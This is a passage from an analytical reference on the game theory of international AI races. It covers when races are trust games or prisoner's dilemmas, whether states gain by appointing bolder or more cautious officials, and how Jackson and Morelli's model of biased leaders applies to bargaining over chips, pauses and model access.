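where x is the chance that a slower country beats an accelerating one, A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, and c is the shared cost of acceleration. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the race is a trust game. With the invented figures from the first section (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25), the dividing line is a cost of 2. A state that puts the cost at 3 is in a trust game, but an official who puts it at 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma and always accelerates. If the rival also puts the cost at 3, it will accelerate in reply, and each country's payoff drops from 6 to 3.

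In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries play a game of chicken only if the slower country is more likely to win and either coming second is better than coming first or acceleration does good overall. They therefore call the game unrealistic for AGI.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust game. They give each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Cooperation should therefore survive a good deal of suspicion, but not if the rival's decisions were plainly made by someone who would always race.

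*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, puts the boundary between the two games at W/(W + D), where W here is the value of winning and D the harm from doom. The race is a trust game if the chance of losing control is greater than this. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10 per cent. Suppose two states both put the chance at 20 per cent and one of them appoints an official who puts it at 5 per cent. The official will race even if the other state pauses. The other state will then race too, because in this model pausing while a rival races is worse than racing unless doom is certain.

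In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that advocates of racing treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma and overestimate the benefits of winning. They argue that a rival could steal the winner's models or attack its data centres before the winner dominated anyone, and that racing itself makes disaster more likely. When they lower the payoffs to reflect these risks, a state no longer gains by racing while its rival pauses.

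They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. But a reckless delegate whom the state could not dismiss would give the rival that certainty. They also think that racing can persuade an opponent that restraint is impossible, even when it isn't. Dung also co-wrote the Roussel paper, so the two papers' doubts about the prisoner's dilemma are not fully independent.

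None of these authors treats the race as a give-way game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, comes closest. It classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and brinkmanship as chicken, which is a give-way game. A reckless official might therefore be more useful in a particular confrontation, such as one over threats to attack data centres, than in the race as a whole, but the same official would probably have to handle both.

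The game may also change while the delegate is in office. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that summarises the Roussel paper, judges from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. That would put them in the Preemption world, where a reckless appointment makes no difference. The essay also argues that researchers, the public and governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but its evidence is mostly open letters, polls and new safety institutes, which do not show that any government has become willing to pause. If governments came to fear the danger enough to enter the Trust world, an accelerationist appointed earlier could become the reason they kept racing, especially if the state had made the official hard to dismiss.

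## Choosing how fast to race: a worked contest

A government can adjust how fast it races, for example by buying more or fewer chips or by testing a system for two months instead of six, and its rival can do the same. Whether appointing a bolder official helps the state then depends on how much the rival slows down in response and how much extra danger the state accepts to achieve this.

### An early model of the race

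In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses any safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

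Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 per cent. Two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 both choose full safety. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

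Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so their model can't show what happens when one side appoints a different kind of leader. The risk in the model also depends only on the winner's safety level, so a team that falls behind adds no danger.

### A contest with a shared catastrophe

The following model and its numbers were invented for this reference as an illustration. Each side chooses its own delegate, and speed by either side is dangerous.

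Side 1 chooses a speed s₁ and side 2 a speed s₂, at the same time. Their total speed is S = s₁ + s₂. The chance of catastrophe is rS, where r is the danger that each unit of speed adds. If there is no catastrophe, side 1 wins a prize worth 1 with probability s₁/S, and otherwise side 2 wins it. The loser gets 0. A catastrophe costs side 1 an amount D₁ and side 2 an amount D₂, so a cost of 4 means that a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good. Side 1's expected payoff is

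(1 − rS) × s₁/S − rS × D₁,

which is the same as

s₁/S − r × s₁ − rS × D₁.

Suppose that side 1's delegate acts on a cost d₁, which may differ from the true cost D₁. A little more speed raises s₁/S at a rate of s₂/S², and it raises the expected loss at a rate of r(1 + d₁). The delegate speeds up until the two are equal. Writing x for 1 + d₁ and y for 1 + d₂, the two delegates' choices satisfy

s₂/S² = rx and s₁/S² = ry.

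Adding these equations gives 1/S = r(x + y), so the chance of catastrophe, rS, is 1/(x + y). Multiplying the equation for s₁ by S gives side 1's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, s₁/S = y/(x + y). Each side's chance of winning therefore rises with the other side's fear.

The chance of catastrophe does not depend on the danger r. If safety research halved r, both sides would double their speed and the chance of catastrophe would stay the same. The effect is weaker in published models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When Gan makes safety research more productive, the companies race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

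A delegate may act as if the cost of catastrophe were 1, when it is really 4, because they think a catastrophe would do less harm. They may instead accept the cost of 4 but believe that each unit of speed is only two-fifths as dangerous as it really is, which leads to the same choice. Or they may hate the rival more. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a cost of 4 corresponds to an enmity of 0.2 and a cost of 1 to an enmity of 0.5. In this model, an accelerationist and a nationalist could therefore race at the same speed.

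The table gives the results for the cases below. Speed is scaled so that each unit adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Payoffs are based on the true costs, whatever the delegates believe.

| True costs (side 1, side 2) | Costs the decision-makers act on | Speeds | Chance of catastrophe | Side 1's payoff | Side 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 5.00, 5.00 | 10.0% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
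| 4, 4 | 1, 4 | 10.20, 4.08 | 14.3% | 0.041 | −0.327 |
| 4, 9 | 4, 9 | 4.44, 2.22 | 6.7% | 0.356 | −0.289 |
| 4, 9 | 1, 9 | 6.94, 1.39 | 8.3% | 0.431 | −0.597 |
| 4, 9 | 4, 14 | 3.75, 1.25 | 5.0% | 0.513 | −0.213 |
| 4, 9 | 1, 14 | 5.19, 0.69 | 5.9% | 0.595 | −0.419 |

### Two equally fearful sides

If both true costs are 4 and neither side delegates, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the top of the 5 to 10 per cent range that Gan reports for the median answers in surveys of AI researchers. Each side gets only 0.05. If both could agree to move at the same very slow pace, each would get almost 0.5.

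Now side 1 appoints a delegate who acts on a cost of 1. Side 1's speed doubles, while side 2 slows only from 5 to about 4.1. Side 1 wins safely 61 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent, which is worth 0.16, but its expected loss from catastrophe rises by 0.17, so its payoff falls slightly. Side 2 bears most of the harm, because it loses more often and also faces the higher risk of catastrophe.

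No other delegate would have done better. If T stands for x + y, side 1's true payoff is

(y − D₁)/T − y/T².

When both true costs are 4 and side 2 acts for itself, side 1's payoff is 1/T − 5/T². It is highest, at 0.05, when T is 10, which happens when side 1's decision-maker also acts on a cost of 4. A delegate who acted on a cost of 0 would lower side 1's payoff to 0.028, and one who acted on a cost of 9 would lower it to 0.044.

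### A rival that fears disaster more

Suppose instead that side 2's true cost is 9. Without delegates, side 1 is already twice as likely as side 2 to win if there is no catastrophe. If side 1 appoints a delegate who acts on a cost of 1, its payoff now rises from 0.356 to 0.431, because side 2 slows by more than a third while side 1 speeds up by only about half. The chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 8.3 per cent, and side 2's payoff falls from −0.289 to −0.597.

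Side 1 would gain even more from a delegate who acted on a cost of 0, which would give it 0.463. A small difference between the two sides is enough to make such a delegate its best choice, leaving aside delegates who prefer a catastrophe to defeat. If side 1's true cost is 4, the other side's need only be about 4.7. A government that slightly misjudged its rival's fears could therefore make a bad appointment.

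Side 2 may be more cautious because losing is less bad for it, rather than because it fears catastrophe more. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that loses the race without a catastrophe can still keep part of the value of winning. If side 2 also put the cost of catastrophe at 4 but kept half the value of the prize when it lost this way, it would choose the same speed as a side that put the cost at 9 and kept nothing. A bold delegate is therefore effective against a rival that can accept losing.

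### The more fearful side's best delegate

The original argument for delegation concerns a state that fears catastrophe more than its rival does, which here is side 2. If side 2 appointed a bold delegate who acted on a cost of 1 while side 1 acted for itself, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6.7 to 14.3 per cent, and side 2's payoff would fall from −0.289 to −0.673.

Side 2 gains by appointing someone more cautious than itself. If its delegate acts on a cost of 14, side 2's payoff rises to −0.213. Its chance of winning falls, but side 1 responds by slowing from 4.44 to 3.75, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 5 per cent. Side 1's payoff rises too. If side 1 had kept its old speed, side 2's payoff would have fallen to about −0.305, so side 2 gains only because side 1 slows.

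Each side also gains from appointing its preferred delegate if the other side has already appointed one. Side 2 gets −0.419 instead of −0.597 by answering a bold delegate with a cautious one. Compared with no delegation, delegation by both sides lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.9 per cent but leaves side 2 worse off.

The model overstates the case for caution. As side 2's delegate becomes more cautious, side 2's payoff rises toward 0 and it barely races, because side 1 can then win while barely racing itself. A real government would still want powerful AI for its economy and army, and would develop it at some pace even without a rival.

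### Favourites and underdogs

The kind of delegate a side should want depends on whether it is likely to win. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) studied rivals who spend effort to win a prize when one of them can commit to its effort in advance. With two unequal players, the favourite commits to more effort than it would otherwise have chosen, and the underdog commits to less.

The reason is that the two players respond differently to each other, as Possajennikov (2008) shows in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* by deriving the slope of a player's best reply. The favourite, who is putting in more effort, responds to a small increase in the opponent's effort by doing more, so effort is a strategic complement for that player. The underdog responds by doing less, which makes effort a strategic substitute.

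The same thing happens in the illustration. The favourite gains from a bold delegate because the underdog, with less chance of catching up, slows down. The underdog gains from a cautious delegate because the favourite then has less need to hurry. If the sides are level, a small change in one side's speed has no effect on the other's. Possajennikov proves that, under fairly general conditions, neither player in an even two-player contest gains by committing to an effort level. In that proof, each player bears the burden of only its own effort, whereas here each side's speed also endangers the other. The formula for side 1's payoff still gives the same result.

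*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports a laboratory contest in which behaviour partly matched the theory. Favourites who moved first put in more effort than they would have in a simultaneous contest, and underdogs often chose their best reply. Together, the players wasted significantly more of the prize than they would have without the chance to commit.

*A model of strategic delegation in contests between groups* (2008) analyzes a choice similar to that of a national leader. The members of each group value the prize differently, and the member with the median valuation chooses a delegate. That member usually picks someone else, who may be more or less "radical", depending on who moves first and how aggressive the two median members are. Very unequal outcomes are almost certain even if the median members value the prize almost equally, which resembles the jump to an extreme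 delegate in the illustration. Delegation can also reduce the total resources the groups use.

A third competitor changes the result for evenly matched sides. Dixit found that when there are many players and none is more likely than not to win, any one of them will commit to extra effort. Suppose three sides each have a true cost of 4. Without delegates, the chance of catastrophe is 13.3 per cent and each side gets −0.244. If one side appoints a delegate who acts on a cost of 1, its payoff rises to −0.111, while the payoffs of the other two fall to −0.528 each and the chance of catastrophe rises to 16.7 per cent. All three sides have the same incentive to delegate, and if they all act on it, the chance of catastrophe is 33 per cent and each side gets −1.11.

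So it matters whether the race has two serious competitors or more than two. Gan also finds that each company has a stronger incentive to race when more companies compete. He cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting up an industry shifts its resources towards speed.

Gan's model gives a different result for two equal companies. If one slows a little, the other does too, because its better chance of winning gives it more to lose from a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a slightly bolder company would make its rival speed up. In an even race, a side might therefore gain by appointing a slightly cautious delegate, whereas in the illustration neither a cautious nor a bold delegate helps.

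### A fearful state that is ahead

In the cases so far, a side is the favourite only because it fears catastrophe less. A side can also be ahead because it has better chips, more researchers or a head start. Suppose side 1 still has a true cost of 4 and side 2 a true cost of 9, but each unit of side 2's speed counts five times as much towards winning as a unit of side 1's, while adding the same danger. Side 2 is now the favourite, even though it fears catastrophe more.

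| Side 2's decision-maker | Speeds (side 1, side 2) | Chance of catastrophe | Side 1's payoff | Side 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side 2 itself, cost 9 | 4.63, 2.06 | 6.7% | 0.022 | 0.041 |
| Delegate, cost 1 | 1.81, 3.86 | 5.7% | −0.146 | 0.352 |

The bold delegate raises side 2's payoff from 0.041 to 0.352. The chance of catastrophe falls because side 1, with little hope of catching a determined leader, slows by more than side 2 speeds up. Those who argue for a less cautious delegate expect this outcome.

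Side 2 becomes the favourite only when each unit of its speed counts a little more than twice as much as side 1's. This lead must also let side 2 make more progress for the same danger. If danger rose in proportion to progress, whichever side made it, side 2 would lose its advantage, because an advantage in the model depends on how much danger a side must create to improve its chances. A state that knew how to train capable systems more safely would have this kind of lead, but one that had more chips might find that they brought extra danger too.

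### Optimists who slow the race

Englmaier's research tournaments seem to offer a happier result, since all firms gain by hiring overoptimistic managers. In the model, two firms sell the same product, and customers buy from the cheaper one. Before the firms set prices, each firm's manager spends money on research to reduce production costs, and luck also affects the result. The firm with the lower cost takes the whole market and earns the difference between the two costs, while the other earns nothing. The managers care about winning because it brings them a private benefit, such as promotion.

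A manager who thinks the race is close spends heavily on research, because a little more could decide it. An overoptimistic manager wrongly believes the firm has a head start, expects to win comfortably, and therefore sees less point in spending more.

As an invented example, suppose that luck can raise or lower each firm's cost by up to 0.5, with all values equally likely, and that winning is worth 1 to a manager. Cutting costs by x requires research spending of x²/2. Unbiased managers each cut costs by 1, spending 0.5. The owners would prefer managers who believed in a head start of 0.5, because they would cut costs by only 0.5, spending 0.125. Each firm would still win half the time, and average profit per firm would rise from a loss of 0.33 to a gain of 0.04.

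The best degree of optimism depends on how much luck matters. If the range of luck in the example were either 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5, owners would want managers who believed in a head start of 0.375. When luck matters a lot, managers spend little anyway and need less restraining. When it hardly matters, a small extra effort can win the market, so owners cannot risk having a complacent manager. Englmaier therefore expects to find the most optimistic managers where research is moderately risky, in the sense of unpredictable rather than prone to accidents.

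Englmaier's result does not carry over easily to an AI race. The firms in the tournament waste money, but neither can destroy the other by accident. Because there is no shared catastrophe, the model can't represent a manager who is wrong about the danger or be used to test whether a fearless delegate would help. An owner in the tournament gains when the manager does less, whereas an accelerationist is supposed to race harder so that the rival slows down.

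The gain also has little to do with influencing the rival. In the model's equations, each manager's spending depends only on that manager's own optimism, so firm 2's manager spends the same whoever firm 1 hires, even though Englmaier presents the hiring decision as a commitment in Schelling's sense. The owners gain because optimism offsets their managers' excessive eagerness to win. The cost reduction of 0.5 in the example is also what the owners would choose themselves. A government with an AI chief who wanted victory more than the government did could use optimism in the same way to restrain that official.

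In contest models too, confidence in winning tends to slow a race between two sides. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) studies players who overestimate how much their effort affects the result. In the simplest Tullock contest, as in the illustration, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. When two equally able players compete, the more overconfident one puts in less effort, and more overconfidence in either player reduces the effort of both. With more than two players, overconfidence can increase effort. A later version of the paper (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) finds that, in these larger contests, overconfidence increases effort when it is low relative to the number of players and reduces effort when it is high.

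This kind of optimist can be compared with a fearless delegate in the same example, where both true costs are again 4. If side 1 appoints a delegate who shares its view of the danger but believes that its own speed counts double towards winning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 10 to 9.5 per cent. Side 1's payoff stays at about 0.05, while side 2's rises to 0.098. If both sides appoint such a delegate, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8.7 per cent and each side gets 0.109. Both sides would gain, as in Englmaier's tournament, but neither has an incentive to go first.

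### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration assumes that slower is always safer, and that speeding up by a given amount always adds the same danger. Gan gives reasons to doubt both. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer, so delay would increase the danger if safety research achieved nothing. Computing power also keeps growing while a company waits. In Gan's main example, halving the share of computing power that goes to research delays the end of the race only from 18 months to about 22.

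Each side in the illustration also chooses its speed only once, so neither can pause and let the other catch up, as the leader can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that model, only the leading firm creates danger, so a rival that slowed down in response to a bold delegate would improve safety only if it had been in the lead.

The chance of catastrophe in the illustration can't exceed 50 per cent unless someone prefers a catastrophe to the rival's victory. Gan's main example uses 75 per cent, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 per cent, which is the risk in the illustration when each side puts the loss from catastrophe at 1.

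Tan's objection that the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision does not apply here, because each side can reduce the danger by slowing down. It would apply if each government thought a catastrophe was equally likely whatever it did. A government would then choose the same speed whether it acted on a harm of 1 or of 9, so changing its delegate would make no difference.

Finally, like the Fershtman–Judd model, the illustration assumes that the appointment is public and that nobody can overrule the delegate. Against a rival whose true cost is 9, appointing the bold delegate in secret would lower side 1's payoff from 0.356 to 0.284. If the appointment were public, then once side 2 had slowed, side 1 could overrule its delegate and cut its own speed from 6.94 to 3.88, raising its payoff from 0.431 to 0.487.

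## Bargaining through a leader who fears conflict less

In the races and contests described so far, a rival could respond to a bold delegate only by changing its own behaviour, such as by pausing or slowing down. Rivals can also negotiate. A rival may offer territory, money or technology to avoid a fight, and it will offer more to an opponent whose leader seems ready to fight. A state with a bold leader might therefore win concessions without fighting.

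Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, worked out when this succeeds.

### The price of peace

The model has two countries that might go to war. Each knows the other's wealth and its own chance of winning. War happens if either country chooses it. It destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's. To avoid war, one country can pay the other a transfer. Suppose for now that a country that accepts a transfer keeps the peace.

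Two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. If C is 0.1 and G is 0.4, the winner ends up with 130 and the loser with 50. The average is 90, so each country expects to lose 10 by going to war.

A leader decides whether to go to war, and the leader's gains and losses may differ from the country's. Political bias, B, is the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1 and weighs war as the country does. A leader who owns 1 per cent of the country's wealth but would receive 3 per cent of the spoils has a bias of 3. The gains can also be glory or power. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

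If p is the chance of winning, a leader wants war when

B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth).

In the example, this condition is 20B > 30, so a leader wants war if B is above 1.5. Dividing both sides by B shows that a leader with a bias of 3 acts as if losses were a third of their true size, much as a manager in Fershtman and Judd's model counts only part of the firm's costs.

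Such a leader will still accept peace for a payment. In the example, the smallest transfer the leader will accept is 20 − 30/B, which is 10 when the bias B is 3. An unbiased leader on the other side will pay up to 10, because war would cost their country 10 on average. The two countries therefore avoid war, and the one with the biased leader ends up with 110 and the other with 90.

The gain depends entirely on the transfer. Without transfers, citizens would always do best with an unbiased leader, since the only decision left would be whether to fight. Two unbiased leaders never go to war if they can make binding deals, because at most one of them wants war and the other can always offer a large enough transfer to prevent it.

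### Why both sides cannot push bias far

The table shows each country's expected wealth, country 1's first, if leaders can only have a bias of 1 or 3.

| | Country 2's leader has bias 1 | Country 2's leader has bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's leader has bias 1 | 100, 100 | 90, 110 |
| Country 1's leader has bias 3 | 110, 90 | 90, 90 |

If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war and neither will pay, so war follows. Jackson and Morelli compare the choice of leaders to the game of chicken, with one country choosing a biased leader and the other an unbiased one. The comparison is slightly loose because a country facing a leader with a bias of 3 gets 90 whether it pays or fights. A bias just under 3 would break the tie, since the country would then lose slightly less by paying than by fighting.

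When countries can choose any bias, several peaceful outcomes are stable. If country 1 receives the transfer, the two biases must satisfy

B₁ × (B₂ − 0.5) = 1.5.

At one extreme, if the leaders of countries 1 and 2 have biases of 3 and 1, country 2 pays a transfer of 10. Biases of 2 and 1.25 lead to a transfer of 5, and if both are 1.5, neither country pays. Country 2 can limit what it pays by choosing a slightly biased leader too, because a leader who minds war less will pay less to avoid it. If country 1 then chose a leader who asked for more, the two would go to war.

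The paper's general result, Proposition 5, is that a peaceful equilibrium always exists and that in any such equilibrium both biases are at least 1 and at least one is higher. If one country chooses first, it picks the highest bias that the other will still pay for, which is 3 in the example.

The outcome can be much worse if the two countries choose their leaders at the same time. If both pick a bias above 3, each faces an opponent who demands more than 10, so neither gains by switching to an unbiased leader, and they fight a war that no citizen wants. Jackson and Morelli consider this outcome less reasonable than the peaceful ones, because a country would choose so high a bias only if it already expected the other to do so.

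A weaker country can use the same tactic. Suppose country 1 has a wealth of only 50 and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, so country 1 would win a third of the time. Country 2 would still pay up to 10 to avoid war, but country 1 now needs a leader with a bias of 5.5 to demand that much. An underdog that can demand payment for peace may therefore want a bold delegate, whereas in the racing contest of the previous section it gained from a cautious one, because the favourite could then slow down.

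### Choosing a leader before the stakes are known

Countries choose leaders years before they know what a particular crisis will involve. In Jackson and Morelli's Example 6, wealth stays at 100 each, the cost of war at 0.1 and the odds of winning even, but the spoils can be either 0.4 or 0.6. Country 1 chooses its leader first, and country 2 sees the choice and responds with an unbiased leader. The countries learn the size of the spoils only after both have chosen.

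| Country 1's leader | Transfer demanded if spoils are 0.4 | Transfer demanded if spoils are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Bias 3 | 10 | 16.7, so country 2 fights |

Country 2 will pay up to 10 whether the spoils are small or large, because larger spoils raise what it could win as much as what it could lose. A bias of 2 therefore always avoids war. A bias of 3 yields the most when the spoils are small but leads to war when they are large.

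Let q be the probability that the spoils are 0.4. A leader with a bias of 3 brings country 1 a gain of 10 with probability q and a loss of 10 otherwise, which is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

A leader with a bias of 2 is worth

5q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 5q.

The two leaders are equally good when 25q = 20, or q = 0.8, and each is then worth 6. If q is 0.9, the riskier leader is worth 8 and the safer one 5.5. If q is 0.7, the riskier leader is worth 4 and the safer one 6.5. No other bias does better. A bias between 2 and 3 leads to war in the same cases as a bias of 3 but yields less in the others, and a bias below 2 yields less than a bias of 2 without being any safer.

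Country 1 will therefore accept up to a 20 per cent chance of war, even though its citizens would lose from war and a safe alternative is available. Jackson and Morelli conclude that if enforceable deals make it profitable to choose biased leaders, and no one can predict the circumstances those leaders will face, then the possibility of a deal can indirectly cause war.

The leaders in these examples face a single crisis. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. They find that a country able to select its leader will always select one biased towards war, and that war sometimes comes only after a long delay. If power is uneven, a country may select an aggressive leader who eventually takes it to war. They suggest that badly disadvantaged rebel groups in civil wars might choose such leaders. So an appointment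 that has produced concessions for years may still end in war.

### Risk aversion at the bargaining table

A leader with a high political bias discounts the loss from defeat as well as the destruction war brings to both sides. An accelerationist might dread defeat and discount only the shared destruction. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) defines bias in a way that fits this case better, with the leader bearing a smaller or larger share of the cost of war than an ordinary citizen does.

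In the even contest with spoils of 0.4, a leader who completely ignored the destruction would see war as a fair bet, with an equal chance of winning or losing 40. Such a leader would not prefer war to peace, and so could not demand anything under Jackson and Morelli's rule that a country pays the smallest transfer that avoids war. If the country had a 70 per cent chance of winning, an unbiased leader could demand 6 and one who ignored the destruction could demand 16. The rival would accept either demand, since it would pay up to 26 to avoid war. An accelerationist leader therefore helps a stronger country but not an evenly matched one.

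If the two sides split the difference instead, even a side that is equal to its rival can gain by appointing a leader who ignores the destruction. That leader would accept a transfer as low as 0 and the other leader would pay up to 10, so they settle on 5. Two unbiased leaders would settle on 0.

Splitting the difference is a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under this solution, a less risk-averse bargainer gets a better deal than a more risk-averse one would from the same opponent.

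Suppose two sides divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. Under Nash's bargaining solution, each gets 50 if neither is risk-averse. If one side values x units at √x, a common way to represent risk aversion, it gets only 33. It could get 50 by sending a negotiator who was not risk-averse. If both sides were equally risk-averse and both sent such negotiators, they would still get 50 each and lose nothing, because the two sides always agree under Nash's solution. The solution therefore leaves out the danger of failing to agree, which worries Jackson and Morelli.

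Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out something odd about the result. The units are certain once the sides agree, so it is unclear what risk the cautious side is avoiding. The usual answer is the risk that talks fail, but the model does not include a probability of failure. Volij and Winter used a different theory of choice, which separates a person's attitude to risk from how much they value extra money. Under that theory, risk aversion makes no difference when the outcome is certain, and a player who loves risk does worse the more they love it.

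Even in the standard theory, risk aversion is sure to weaken a bargainer only if the agreement itself is safe. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can help a player if an agreement might leave them worse off than no agreement, because a cautious player needs better terms to accept that risk.

In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues find that greater caution weakens a player's bargaining power and also changes how much there is to gain from a deal. In one of their examples, two equally risk-averse players share the risk of an agreement equally. Extra caution by one can hurt the other only if the cautious player would bear more risk with a deal than without one. This happens when the total outcome of the agreement has more than four times the variance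 (a measure of how widely outcomes spread) that the cautious player faces without a deal.

A bold negotiator would therefore be useful in AI talks if racing were far more dangerous than the proposed deal. But a deal might leave much of the danger, for instance by letting both sides continue more slowly. A cautious negotiator would then demand something in return for accepting the remaining danger, while a bold one might settle for too little.

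The negotiator also needs to be bold about the risks that matter most, which are those involving a breakdown of talks or a very bad deal. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, proved that a bargainer who is bolder than another about these risks can be more cautious about almost all others and still be tougher against every opponent. An official known for caution over budgets and safety tests might be a tough negotiator if they did not fear a return to racing, and a reputation for general recklessness would add nothing to their bargaining strength.

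In some models, appearing timid can even be an advantage. Osborne found that in a simple bargaining game where a player's actions can reveal how risk-averse they are, a player may want to appear more risk-averse than they are.

### What an AI rival could concede

None of this work concerns AI, so applying it to AI requires deciding what would replace the transfer. A rival could slow its AI development, sell or stop withholding computer chips and the materials for making them, or give access to its most capable models.

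Chips and materials are already part of the bargaining between the United States and China. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before President Trump visited China in November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). The disputes over chips remained unresolved at the summit (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Days later, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony while it waited to see how Washington would enforce its new chip rules (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026).

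Each government was holding back something the other wanted, but this does not show that either had chosen a negotiator for strategic reasons. Jackson and Morelli assume that one person decides for each country, whereas the American administration was divided over chip sales, as Hindustan Times also noted. A rival that sees a divided government may wait for the more accommodating officials to prevail, even if the official leading the talks is bold.

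Chips also make the recipient stronger, which matters if the recipient can take them and race anyway. Jackson and Morelli's Example 4 shows the problem. Both countries again have a wealth of 100 and even odds of winning, but C and G are both 0.1. One leader is unbiased and the other has a bias of 4. With a binding treaty, a transfer of 1.25 would keep the peace. Without one, the transfer must be at least 6.25 for the recipient to no longer want war after receiving it. A transfer of 8 works. A transfer of 10 fails if it raises the recipient's chance of winning to three-quarters, because the recipient is then strong enough to attack. A country that gave up too many chips could similarly end up facing a rival with more reason to race.

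Giving another state access to a model might avoid this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips with built-in controls that other parties can check. A developer's model could run on such chips held by the other state. That state could use the model privately, and the developer could not withdraw access, but the developer's safeguards would remain in place and the model's inner workings would stay hidden.

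A promise to slow down is harder to rely on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a verified pause between the United States and China, in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Computing power would keep growing during the pause even if both sides complied, so the longer the pause lasted, the less time a side that cheated would need to pass the level at which development had stopped.

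Such promises are less reliable from a delegate who fears catastrophe less. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state breaks an agreement if the better chance of winning outweighs the extra risk of catastrophe. Suppose that cheating would raise a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 4. If winning is worth 1, a state that values avoiding catastrophe at 4 would gain 0.10 and lose 0.16 by cheating, so it would keep its word. A delegate who values avoiding catastrophe at 1 would lose only 0.04, and would cheat. A rival who understood this would concede less in return for the delegate's promise than for the state's. Some theorists and historians argue that hawks are better placed to make agreements, but their reasons concern public opinion at home.

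The same delegate might ask for the wrong concession. If a rival offered to slow down enough to cut the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, the state would value the offer at 0.16 and the delegate at 0.04. If the rival offered chips that raised the state's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, both would value them at 0.05. The delegate would take the chips, although the state would much rather have the slowdown.

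States can obtain some concessions without a tough negotiator. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI. All states therefore have an incentive to share ways to control it, even with opponents. A bold delegate who demanded concessions in return for safety research, or pressed a rival for research it would have shared anyway, would only hinder this sharing.

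### When refusal could mean catastrophe

War in Jackson and Morelli's model also harms both sides, so the analogy does not fail just because an AI catastrophe would be shared. The important difference is that the harm from AI could be larger, and very little is known about it.

If war destroyed 40 per cent of each country's wealth instead of 10 per cent, with spoils of 0.4 and even odds, each country would expect to lose 40 by fighting. An unbiased leader would pay up to 40 for peace, but even a leader who cared nothing about losses would accept 20, the average value of the spoils. The first country to appoint such a leader would therefore gain nearly 20, with no risk that an unbiased opponent would refuse to pay.

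If both countries appointed such leaders, there would be war and each would be left with 60. Suppose each country chooses between this leader and an unbiased one without knowing the other's choice. In the symmetric equilibrium, each appoints the fearless leader half the time. War follows a quarter of the time, and average wealth is 90, compared with 100 if neither country could appoint such a leader. A greater shared danger makes a fearless leader more effective against a frightened opponent, but it also makes the outcome much worse when both sides have one.

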